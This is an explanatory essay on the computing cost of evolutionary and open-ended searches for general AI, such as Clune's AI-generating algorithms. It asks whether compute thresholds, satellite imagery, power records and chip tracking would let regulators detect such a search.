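# The computing cost of evolutionary AI search, and whether it makes such search visible and easy to regulate

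## Why would the cost of a search for AI matter to a regulator?

Evolutionary AI search means trying to build AI systems by automated trial and error. Researchers write an algorithm that produces many candidate systems, tests them, discards most of them and makes new candidates from the rest. They have used such methods for decades on narrow tasks, such as finding a good layout for a network that recognises images. Some hope to use such an algorithm to discover general AI, meaning roughly AI at least as smart as humans.

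That ambition poses a problem for governments, because the people who run such a search do not know in advance what it will find. One reassuring reply is that a search for general AI would need an enormous amount of computation, which would take place in large buildings full of expensive chips that authorities can locate. The amount of computation would therefore help regulators find the search.

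### Two loops

The computing cost of an evolutionary search comes from training many designs. Suppose a programmer wants a neural network (a program that learns from examples by adjusting many numbers, its weights) to read handwritten digits, but does not know how many layers it should have. The programmer writes an outer loop that proposes 20 designs and an inner loop that trains each one on the same digits and counts its errors. The outer loop then keeps the five best designs and makes 20 altered copies of them, which the inner loop trains and tests. Each design under trial is a candidate, the 20 designs held at one time are the population, and one round of proposing, testing and selecting is a generation.

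After 50 generations the inner loop has trained 1,000 networks. If training each one takes 10^15 arithmetic operations, the search has used about 10^18. This total is the search cost, which covers all the computation that the two loops use, including the work on the 999 discarded candidates. Training the network that the programmer keeps accounts for only about a thousandth of the total, so someone who examined only that network would miss most of the computation behind it.

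Biology has the same arrangement on a far larger scale. Evolution is the outer loop that produces brains, and each brain then learns during its lifetime.

### Clune's proposal

The most ambitious version of the idea is the AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, an algorithm that itself learns how to produce general AI. Clune, a computer scientist then at Uber AI Labs and the University of Wyoming, introduced the term in *AI-GAs* (2019) and contrasted it with the "manual path" that most of the field was following. On the manual path, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence one by one, and eventually a team has to combine dozens or hundreds of them into a working machine.

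He gave two main reasons for trying something else. The first is that learned solutions have tended to replace handmade ones in machine learning. Computer vision, for example, moved from hand-coded systems to hand-designed features that a learning algorithm combined, and then, from about 2012, to networks that learn the whole task from images. The second is that the approach has already worked once, when Darwinian evolution, a very simple algorithm, eventually produced the human mind.

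An AI-GA would have to learn three things that people otherwise supply, which Clune calls pillars. Researchers had studied one of them, the network's architecture or wiring plan, the most. By 2019 automated searches had found architectures that set records on standard image-recognition tests, even though human designers had worked on those tests for years.

The learning algorithm is another. Clune describes two families of work on it. In one, the inner loop uses a fixed, ordinary training method, and the outer loop looks for starting weights from which that method can master a new task in very few steps. In the other, the outer loop trains a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one step to the next, until the network's own activity does the learning. The network can then improve during a task even while its weights stay fixed.

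The remaining part is the training environments, which Clune considered the hardest. An algorithm called POET (Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer), which Clune developed with colleagues, automates the choice of what a learner should practise on and in what order. It was designed for a simulated robot on obstacle courses, and starts with one easy course and one controller for the robot. When the controller does well enough, POET copies the course and makes a small change, such as widening a gap. It keeps the new course only if the course is neither too hard for all the existing controllers nor too easy for any of them. It then copies in the controller that does best there and trains it further. Training on the older courses continues in parallel, and sometimes a controller from one course replaces a controller on another that has stopped improving. Each active course adds another controller to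 train.

POET could vary only a few features of one kind of terrain. Clune had in mind an open-ended search that would keep inventing and solving challenges until one of the solutions was general AI. Nobody had tried to combine the three parts when he wrote.

Clune objects to calling this approach evolutionary, partly because he feared that colleagues who had written off evolutionary methods would dismiss the idea unread, but mainly because the label is inaccurate. The outer loop can use an evolutionary algorithm, but it can also follow a gradient, a calculation of which small change to each weight would most improve the result. Clune's own Generative Teaching Networks use gradients. One network makes training data, a student network learns from it, and the researchers trace the student's test score back through the whole learning process to improve the teacher. This procedure has two loops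 but needs no population. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) likewise defines open-ended search without regard to the underlying algorithm. A regulator who wrote a rule about mutation and selection would therefore miss a search that did the same job with gradients, but every version of the search has to run on hardware.

Clune expects AI-GAs to need "extraordinary amounts of computation by today's standards" and says the manual path is more compute-efficient. AI-GAs need so much because each step of the outer loop includes at least one full course of learning, often over many tasks, and some methods must also keep track of that whole course to improve on it. Generating the environments alone might take orders of magnitude more computation than anyone had in 2019.

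Clune does not estimate the total computation, though, and he does not expect it to stay near the amount evolution used. The research programme aims to find shortcuts, and he predicts that a good abstraction of what environments did in natural evolution will reduce the computation by orders of magnitude. He describes the goal as an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA) that does not need a planet-sized computer. His claim is therefore that the search needs a lot of computation by 2019 standards and compared with the manual path, and he was working to reduce that amount.

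Team size also matters to a regulator, because outsiders can notice a large staff. In Clune's account, the manual path may end in something like the Apollo program, with a very large team working for years, while an AI-GA lets a small team start at once on an algorithm that might produce general AI. Barnett (2026) observes in *The Closing Window* that few researchers can push the frontier forward, so a government could find it hard to recruit them into a secret programme unnoticed. A small team whose algorithm needs a great deal of computing reveals less through its hiring, so the main clue is its hardware.

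An inefficient search may also produce an efficient AI. Clune wants an inefficient outer loop to yield learners that, like people, can pick up a new problem from a handful of examples. Ordinary models already show a similar difference. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the graphics processors that do most AI computation), while a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Once a search succeeds, its most visible stage may be over, so a regulator that wants to use the search's heavy use of computing to control it has to act before then.

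### Why computation appeals to regulators

The unit of computation is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. A FLOP figure is a total number of operations, unlike FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, 10^24 FLOP would take about 5,300 of these chips a week, and 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 of them a year. Real training runs well below a chip's top speed and newer chips are much faster, so these figures show only the scale.

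Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that computation is a better target for regulators than the other ingredients of AI, such as data, algorithms and people. They reason that regulators can detect computation, measure it and deny people access to it, and that few firms can make the hardware.

Large-scale computing is detectable because the hardware takes up so much space and power. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, the A100's successor, draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. The largest data centres cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and an allocation of power.

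Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging a cable. Two parties also cannot use the same processing time. Algorithms are harder to contain because people can copy them for free. The US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and Sastry and colleagues consider this typical of government attempts to contain such methods.

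Computing power is easier to measure than the talent of a research group. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed and memory, which gives them a fair idea of what a cluster could do in a given time.

An authority that wanted to know where new AI chips were going would have to watch only a handful of factories, because chip production is concentrated in a few companies. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print them, and three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

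An AI-GA is an algorithm, and Sastry and colleagues rate algorithms as hard to detect and hard to keep people from using. Someone could email the code for a search across a border, but the machines to run it would have to be physically shipped. If authorities can regulate such a search at all, they will probably have to do it through the chips it runs on.

Heim and Koessler give further reasons to base rules on the amount of computation used in training. Among models trained in the same way, it tracks capabilities, and therefore risks, fairly well. A developer can estimate it before training starts, a cloud provider can check the figure, and the rules would not affect small firms, which cannot afford large runs. They recommend using it as a first filter to identify models that need closer scrutiny, but warn that it is too crude to determine what should then happen to those models.

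The computation needed for an open-ended search would be harder to estimate in advance. Its operators could state how many chips they had booked and for how long, but not how much computation they would need to succeed.

Lawmakers and researchers often base AI rules on a training compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. There are three main thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning all training above 10^24 FLOP, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and California's SB 53 classes a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP as a frontier model. Whether a search counts towards any of these thresholds depends on how each rule adds up the computation.

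The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose shows how regulators could enforce rules based on the amount of computing used in training. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval. Member states would locate existing AI chips, track new ones as they leave the factory, and verify what the chips in monitored data centres are doing. Scher and colleagues consider the scheme practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them.

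### The argument, and who makes it

Put together, these pieces yield the following argument:

1. A search for general AI needs a very large amount of computation.
2. Outsiders can see a computation of that size.
3. The search takes a long time.
4. Authorities can therefore find the search and step in before it succeeds.

Clune supplies only the claim about the amount of computation and does not suggest that the expense would alert a regulator. His safety worries are that an AI-GA might acquire dangerous values, that people would not understand how it works, and that it might succeed suddenly. He asks researchers to take precautions and to work closely with specialists in AI safety. He treats the shortage of computation as an obstacle that time and better methods may remove.

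Later work on the safety of open-ended AI also raises other concerns. Ecoffet and colleagues ask how far one can control a search without stifling its creativity. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) lists heavy use of computing resources among the drawbacks, because operators spend a great deal on results that may never come.

The argument that high computing costs make AI easier to control comes from the literature on compute governance, where it concerns the training of large models. In the interview *On the Compute Governance Era and What Has to Come After*, Heim defends limits on access to supercomputers as perhaps the best way to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands. *Thoughts on Hardware / Compute Requirements for AGI* reports that "some people" seem to hope that regulation, monitoring and self-interest will prevent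 anyone from ever making a misaligned human-level AI. That hope is more plausible if the AI can run only on a giant cluster, but the post doubts that this hardware question matters much for governance.

A narrower version of the argument, found in online discussion, does concern search: limits on computation would slow the discovery of a better algorithm, even if they could not restrict its use once someone had found it. Regulators would gain a delay, which is much less than control. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a commentary that considers both evolutionary methods and compute rules, reaches the opposite conclusion, because evolutionary merging of existing models can improve on them with very little computation.

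The four-step argument has no single author. It combines Clune's premise with a conclusion that other people reached about large training runs. Whether that conclusion also applies to search needs checking, because a large training run produces one model, usually on one tightly connected cluster, while a search consists of many separate trials, most of which are discarded.

The argument's steps also differ in what could overturn them. The claim that the search needs a great deal of computation depends on how much a search from scratch would take, how fast efficiency gains lower that amount, and how much is still needed if the search can start from models others have trained. This step is especially important because, according to Barnett's analysis, compute thresholds restrain AI development only while advanced models need large, monitored clusters and anything people can train below the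 threshold stays harmless. If a search could reach a dangerous result with little computation, the argument's remaining steps would not apply to it.

How visible a search is depends on whether outsiders can spot a large computation and tell what it is for, and on whether its operators could split the work among many small sites.

The claim about duration does not follow from the claim about size. The same 10^26 FLOP would keep 10,000 A100s busy for a year, 100,000 of them for about five weeks, or 1,000 of them for ten years. An operator can finish sooner by using more chips, which makes the search easier to detect, or use fewer chips and take longer. For a fixed amount of computation, this trade-off favours the regulator, since the search must be either big or slow. But a slow search gives authorities useful time only if they learn of it and can recognise that it is making progress. If progress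 came in Clune's sudden step, they could not recognise it beforehand.

Even then, authorities need a legal basis to intervene. Current thresholds apply to models and their developers, and a search may run for months before it produces a model that a regulator would recognise as a concern.

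## How much computation would a search from scratch need?

The cost of a search depends on how many candidates it tries and how much work each one takes:

search cost = generations × population × (cost of training one candidate + cost of testing it)

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 generations of 1,000 candidates and uses 10^21 FLOP to train and test each one. The million candidates would take 10^27 FLOP in total. An H100 running at about 40 per cent of its top speed does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, one H100 would need about a month for a single candidate, and 100,000 of them would need nine or ten months for the whole search.

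The formula leaves out the work of proposing candidates because copying a program and changing one line takes almost no computation (unless a language model writes the candidates). Nearly all the computation goes into testing the candidates. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, observe that testing is typically the most computationally intensive part of an evolutionary algorithm. They expect the same of a search for intelligence, since a fair test of an artificial brain would probably have to let it develop, learn and think.

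The terms are multiplied together, so their errors multiply too. If each candidate took ten times as much computation and the search needed 100 times as many candidates, the total would be 10^30 FLOP, and the same cluster would need about 800 years. Nobody knows the number of candidates or the computation per candidate for general AI. The number of candidates depends on how rare good designs are and how well the outer loop uses the results of earlier candidates. The computation per candidate depends on how long candidates must learn before the promising ones stand out.

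### Early searches

Researchers have measured how much computation some searches without pretrained models used, although the tasks were tiny and the figures are now old. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) used evolution to write machine-learning algorithms, starting from a population of empty programs. The search picked a good program, copied it, changed the copy at random (by inserting an instruction to multiply two vectors, for example) and removed the oldest program to make room. The inner loop evaluated each candidate by training it on one set of labelled examples and measuring its errors on another.

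The main experiments each used 10,000 processor cores for five days, and the software could test 2,000 to 10,000 candidate programs a second on each core. At that rate, one run would test between 9 × 10^12 and 4 × 10^13 candidates, although each core held only 100 at a time. The best program distinguished two kinds of small picture with 84 per cent accuracy, compared with 82 per cent for a simple human-designed neural network.

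The team could test so many candidates because each one took almost no computation. It shrank the pictures from 3,072 numbers to 256 or fewer, reused old scores when a new program behaved just like an earlier one, and cut short its tests of weak programs. These measures were necessary because good programs were so rare. For linear regression, which fits a straight-line rule to data, only about one random program in 10^7 beat the textbook method, even after the researchers restricted the search to programs with the right length and operations. For some other simple tasks, it was as few as one in 10^12. On linear regression, evolution found acceptable programs five times as often as random guessing did, and its advantage grew as the tasks got harder. Real and colleagues measured these odds by running searches and counting the successes, which nobody can yet do for general AI.

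*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) reports how much computation Clune and his colleagues used for their obstacle-course search. They trained the robot's controllers with evolution strategies, a method that tests random changes to a network's weights and moves the weights towards the changes that scored well. Each training step tested 512 altered copies of a controller. A run had up to 25,200 rounds with 20 active courses, or at most 2.6 × 10^8 simulated walks, and took about 10 days on 256 cores. *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes a larger version with 60,000 rounds and 40 courses, which took about 12 days on 750 cores.

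If each core did 10^10 useful operations a second, the POET run used about 2 × 10^18 FLOP, the enhanced version about 8 × 10^18 and one large AutoML-Zero run about 4 × 10^19. A single H100 could do the largest of these runs in roughly 30 hours. So a population search can take very little compute when its candidates are small. The argument that such search would be visible and easy to regulate therefore depends on general intelligence being hard enough to find that the search needs far more compute, and these experiments came nowhere near finding it.

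### The computation behind evolution

Natural evolution produced intelligence, and *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation nervous systems did over the course of that evolution. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used several facts about biology as reference points, or anchors, to estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020.

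The evolution anchor multiplies a length of time by a rate of computation. The first animals with neurons appeared around 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to the nearest power of ten, 10^16.

For the rate, she needed the number of animals alive at a typical moment and the computation each one did. She took the nematode, a tiny worm, as the average ancestor. Between 10^20 and 10^22 nematodes are alive today, and one of the best-studied species has about 7,500 connections between its neurons, so she assumed 10^21 animals doing 10^4 FLOP per second each:

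10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^25 FLOP per second

10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

Nematodes matter in a calculation about human intelligence because there are so many of them that their small nervous systems add up. Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. At that rate, seven billion people together perform about 7 × 10^24, slightly less than the nematodes, and for most of history there were far fewer people or none.

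Shulman and Bostrom had earlier made a similar estimate by counting neurons. They assumed that each of the world's 10^19 insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, then multiplied by ten to include other animals, which gave 10^25 neurons. They estimated that simulating a billion years of this neural activity in one year would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, depending mainly on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. The inputs they list, however, seem to put the bottom of the range nearer 10^34. Over a year, the published range is about 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 operations. Cotra's figure falls within that range, but the range is so wide that this only weakly confirms it.

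A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 8 × 10^13 years to perform 10^41 FLOP. That is nearly 6,000 times the age of the universe. Finishing in ten years would require about 8 × 10^17 chips. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in computing, notes that the 10^41 FLOP anchor is 17 orders of magnitude above the computation Google used to train PaLM, a large language model from 2022.

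Cotra in effect treats the anchor as a loose upper bound. She gives it a weight of 10 per cent among her estimates and sees a chance of about 90 per cent that this much computation or less would have been enough with 2020 methods. She bases this partly on a comparison with AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Training AlphaStar took about 10^23 FLOP, which by her figures evolution used in less than a second. If engineers were only as efficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and similar to jellyfish.

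Her other anchors show how much the estimate depends on the method. A human brain does about 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years, so all of evolution took as much computation as 10^17 such lifetimes. Those 32 years are one pass through the inner loop, and everything else that lived did most of the computation in the evolution anchor. Cotra does not expect engineers to match a child's efficiency, so her estimate based on a human lifetime is higher, at about 10^28 FLOP.

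The genome anchor is closer to an estimate for a clever search. Evolution searched through genomes rather than all possible brains, and genomes are much smaller. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes. Cotra estimates that if researchers could search a space of that size with modern training methods, they would need about 3 × 10^33 FLOP, roughly 30 million times less than the evolution anchor. She doubts that anyone could quickly design such a compact architecture, and also gives this estimate a weight of 10 per cent. But it shows how far the total might fall if the outer loop used gradients instead of relying on random mutations.

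### Reasons the figure may be too low

The evolution anchor counts only the computation done by nervous systems. A computer would also have to calculate what each simulated animal sees, touches and eats, which the physical world provided in natural evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt credit this objection to Nuño Sempere in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft review of criticisms. They tried to develop it but found it hard to make progress.

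A rough calculation shows why the answer is so uncertain. Suppose a simulation used as much computation for the environment as for the nervous systems, or another 10^25 FLOP per second. This would only double the anchor. It would allow about 2 × 10^10 operations per second for each square metre of the Earth's surface, which might be enough for the physics of a detailed video game, but only 10,000 per second for each of 10^21 worms. If every worm needed surroundings as detailed as a modest graphics card can produce, at about 10^11 operations per second, the total would rise to about 10^48 FLOP.

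POET is a small example of a search in which the environment and the surrounding software used far more computation than the network. The robot's controller had about 2,700 weights, so choosing one movement took around 5,400 operations. Even if every walk lasted the maximum of 2,000 time steps, the controllers needed only about 3 × 10^15 operations during training, perhaps a thousandth of what 256 cores could do in ten days. The rest of that capacity went to simulating the robot and its course, trying controllers on each other's courses, and overheads.

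How much computation a richer world would add depends on whether general intelligence needs one. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature, and point out that AI programs often learn in very abstract settings, such as mathematics or simple games. They also consider letting simulated creatures control robot bodies in the real world, which would avoid having to simulate physics. But robots move in real time, so important stages of evolution might take millions of years.

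Cotra mentions two further omissions. The anchor starts with neurons, so it leaves out any useful work evolution did before they appeared. For animals with very few neurons, simulating the workings of their DNA might also take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She left the anchor unchanged partly because she thought these omissions might roughly offset the computation that engineers could save.

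Ahuja and Schmidt instead tried to set an upper bound on the total by converting the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun into operations, at the efficiency of a human body or a human brain. This gave bounds of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. The method limits how much computing living things could have done, but not how much a digital computer would need to imitate them and their surroundings, so it does not answer Sempere's objection.

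Another problem is that the anchor counts the computation for only one run of evolution, which succeeded. Shulman and Bostrom ask readers to imagine that intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets that have life. Intelligent beings on such a planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as humans do. If only one Earth in a thousand produced intelligence, repeating the whole process until it worked would take about 10^44 FLOP on average.

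Philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. On one view, called the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers. Every evolved civilisation lives on a planet where intelligence arose, so finding yourself on such a planet is no evidence about how likely intelligence is to evolve. Other philosophers add the self-indication assumption, which favours theories on which more observers like you exist. There would be far more such observers if intelligence evolved easily, so on this view you should be almost certain that it is not extremely hard to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little evidence.

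Those who reject the second assumption can still look at abilities that evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools, and crows and elephants are impressively intelligent too. So the evolution of octopus-level intelligence from that worm was probably not a fluke. But all these animals inherited their nervous systems from the same ancestor, and no other species has reached human intelligence. Luck could therefore have played a large part in the origin of nervous systems or in the later steps to human intelligence.

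Bad odds need not raise the required computation in proportion, however, because one long run can do better than many short ones. Suppose intelligence required ten unlikely steps in sequence. As long as the chance of completing all ten remains small, it rises roughly with the tenth power of the time available, so a run 100 times as long would have about 10^20 times the chance of success. Even if the odds for a planet like the Earth were one in 10^20, one long run might need about 10^43 FLOP, a hundred times the anchor, rather than the 10^61 FLOP needed for many short runs.

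### Reasons it may be far too high

An engineer could avoid much of the waste in evolution, which was not directed at producing intelligence. Large brains use energy and take time to mature, so natural selection often works against them, and in a very dangerous environment an animal may die before it benefits from learning. Shulman and Bostrom add that much selection acted on traits unrelated to thinking, such as those involved in the continuing competition between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal.

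Cotra similarly argues that a search for intelligence would hardly need 10^21 worms at once, since their number in nature depends on how many the soil can feed. She also argues that natural selection is a noisy test of ability because an animal's survival depends heavily on luck, while a programmer could give every candidate the same test. Shulman and Bostrom also think that a good test could be much shorter than an animal's life.

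They do not know how much computation these improvements would save, and suggest that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. With those savings, Cotra's anchor implies that a search would need 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. The first two are far beyond any computer. The last is less than the POET run used, and is surely too low for general AI. The savings are so uncertain that the anchor is of very little use for estimating how much computation an engineered search would need.

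Some of evolution's apparent waste may also have been useful. Clune doubts that a search could select for intelligence from the start. He borrows an example from the researchers Stanley and Lehman, who point out that you cannot breed clever bacteria by giving them IQ tests, because they will all score zero. Even a test that separates candidates may favour those heading towards a dead end.

The POET experiments support this on a small scale. The researchers took three hard courses that POET had invented and solved, and tried to train new controllers directly on each one. The best scores from five attempts per course were 18, 40 and 14, far below the 230 required for success. The robots had learned to stop in front of obstacles to avoid falling. The researchers then tried a series of gradually harder courses leading straight to each target, with as many training steps as POET had used. This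 often worked for the easier targets but failed on the hardest ones, which POET had solved by working on many courses at once and moving controllers between them. An engineer who removed all of evolution's detours might therefore remove some that the search needed.

Clune nonetheless expects a simplified version of natural environments to cut the computation by orders of magnitude. An AI-GA can also start with neural networks and a population of learners. Cotra's figure already includes part of that saving, because the evolution anchor starts with neurons. Clune writes that he would be much more confident that AI-GAs would beat the manual path if vastly more computing became available overnight. His prediction is informed by work on searches like POET, but nobody has tested it at close to the scale general AI might need.

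### The cheapest search that works

If a search needed 10^41 FLOP, nobody could run it, so regulators would have nothing to detect. The argument that such searches would be visible and easy to regulate requires a search that uses enough computation to be noticed but not too much to be run. The important figure for regulation is therefore the least computation a successful search could use, which nobody knows. The table shows how long various amounts of computation would take on 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.

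| Basis for the figure | Search cost (FLOP) | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| One large run by Real and colleagues | about 4 × 10^19 | about 1 second |
| A million candidates at 10^21 each | 10^27 | 9 to 10 months |
| A million candidates at one human lifetime each | 10^30 | 800 years |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 2.4 million years |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 8 × 10^13 years |

Only one of these searches would take the cluster more than a moment but less than a human lifetime. In a day, 100,000 chips could do about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and in ten years about 1.3 × 10^28, which is less than 4,000 times as much. Cotra's anchors run from about 10^28 to 10^41, and Shulman and Bostrom's possible savings cover a range of 20 orders of magnitude, so it would be a coincidence if the computation needed fell between what the chips could do in a day and what they could do in ten years.

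This coincidence would have an explanation if the computation needed starts out impossibly large and falls gradually as methods improve. The first search to succeed would then be one that had only just become feasible, so it would need one of the largest clusters in the world. This is a fair reason to expect the first success to be large, but it assumes that the owners of the largest clusters are trying, and that the requirement falls in small steps. Few groups had worked on AI-GAs when Clune made his proposal, so the requirement could fall well below what a big company can afford before anyone notices. A single good idea about environments could also reduce it by several orders of magnitude at once. And the argument covers only the first success, since later searches could use the same idea on less hardware.

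A regulator relying on size alone would need to know an amount of computation below which no search could produce general AI. The evolution anchor cannot provide this lower bound, since Cotra herself thinks less computation would probably be enough. Past failures are not much help either. Cotra argued in 2020 that training runs of around 10^23 FLOP were probably not enough for transformative AI, because companies could easily have paid for them and would have done so if they had expected such a result. That argument is much weaker for open-ended search, which hardly anyone had tried on that scale, than for a method that many companies are pursuing.

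## Can outsiders see a large computation and tell what it is for?

Even an affordable search needs chips, electricity and a building. To notice it, outsiders would have to find the building and then work out that the chips were searching for general AI, rather than training a chatbot or answering its users. Calling a large computation visible conflates these two tasks, which require very different evidence. Satellite photographs can show cooling equipment, but not which program is running.

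### From FLOP to megawatts

The size of the site depends on how much computation the search needs and how soon the operator wants to finish. An H100 can do at most about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. The rate used so far, 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, is about 40 per cent of that. At this rate, one H100 does about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP in 100 days, so a search needing 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 29,000 H100s for 100 days.

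At 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s, each chip and its share of the server draw about 1.25 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centres adds 14 per cent for networking and other computing equipment. That makes about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, so 29,000 chips need about 40 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads add another 20 to 40 per cent.

An operator could also rent the chips. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that the H800, which has the same top speed as the H100, costs $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The table applies these figures to searches of different sizes.

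| Search cost (FLOP) | H100s needed for 100 days | Power for the computers | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 MW | $1–2 million |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 MW | $10–21 million |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 MW | $100–210 million |
| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 MW | $1–2.1 billion |

A search might use its chips less fully than the table assumes. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 per cent of top speed for ordinary training, and less for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), because it involves a lot of inference (running the model rather than adjusting it). A search that spends most of its time testing candidates could also run well below top speed. At 10 per cent, it would need four times as many chips as the table shows, which would make it easier to find.

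Newer chips, by contrast, reduce the power a search needs. Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI, has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s and draws 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. That is 0.85 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing, so the search that needs 40 megawatts on H100s would need about 25 there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a job that needs 40 megawatts now would need about 10 in three years, even without a better search method.

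### Finding the building

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres, which gives an idea of how much outsiders can learn about sites that nobody is trying to hide. Its staff get leads from company announcements, news and earlier research, then look for the sites in satellite images. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and found buildings that resembled ones they had already identified in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse or factory, an AI data centre has cooling units outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby.

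Outsiders can also estimate a data center's size from its cooling equipment. The analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each on one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. They estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit.

Epoch AI's database of frontier data centers has grown quickly. It began with 13 American sites that held about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By December 2026 it covered 96 sites, and Epoch AI estimated their share at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The firm SemiAnalysis sells similar information to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

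The missing half may not be hidden, since Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024. But it acknowledges that it may miss many data centres under 100 megawatts, and a 40-megawatt site falls in that range. Some of Amazon's standard buildings can also hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious cooling fans outside.

Observers who look for smaller sites can find some. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100s. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A one-megawatt site can use the kind of air-cooled chiller that hospitals and supermarkets have. A hundred chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

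The 10-megawatt limit is rough because it comes from a single analysis. A program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts in its test but missed the four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. Intelligence agencies may do better. If the limit is about right, a 100-day search would be detectable from above at 10^26 FLOP but not at 10^25. An operator willing to wait 290 days could do 10^26 FLOP with 10,000 chips, which would put the search right at the limit.

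Electricity records also provide evidence, because a data centre's demand stays nearly flat while most businesses use much less power at night. A utility can easily see a constant 10-megawatt load, but aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have loads like that too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone. A 10^24 FLOP search would need only a few hundred kilowatts, and a data centre drawing that amount is hard to pick out among ordinary commercial customers.

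Chip sales also leave records. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owned them. They think further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. A 10^26 FLOP search would need only about 3 per cent of that million. Knowing who owns a chip also does not reveal where it is.

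Data centres contain many specialised parts besides chips, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests examining suppliers' records and then inspecting suspicious sites. Inspectors could also compare a building with its design documents to check for hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear facilities. Epoch AI estimates capital costs at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment, so a new 40-megawatt site would cost about $1.5 billion. Few organisations could spend that much without lenders, investors or contractors knowing, but a 0.4-megawatt site would cost only about $15 million.

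People may also reveal a secret project. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and interviews by international authorities as ways to discover one, and rates them highly feasible within a year. These methods work less well for small sites, which employ fewer people.

A government could hide a data centre more easily than a company could. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out hidden sites with the computing power of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. The electricity would not have to come from the public grid, because reactors like those on some aircraft carriers can generate up to the low hundreds of megawatts, several times what a 10^26 FLOP search would use.

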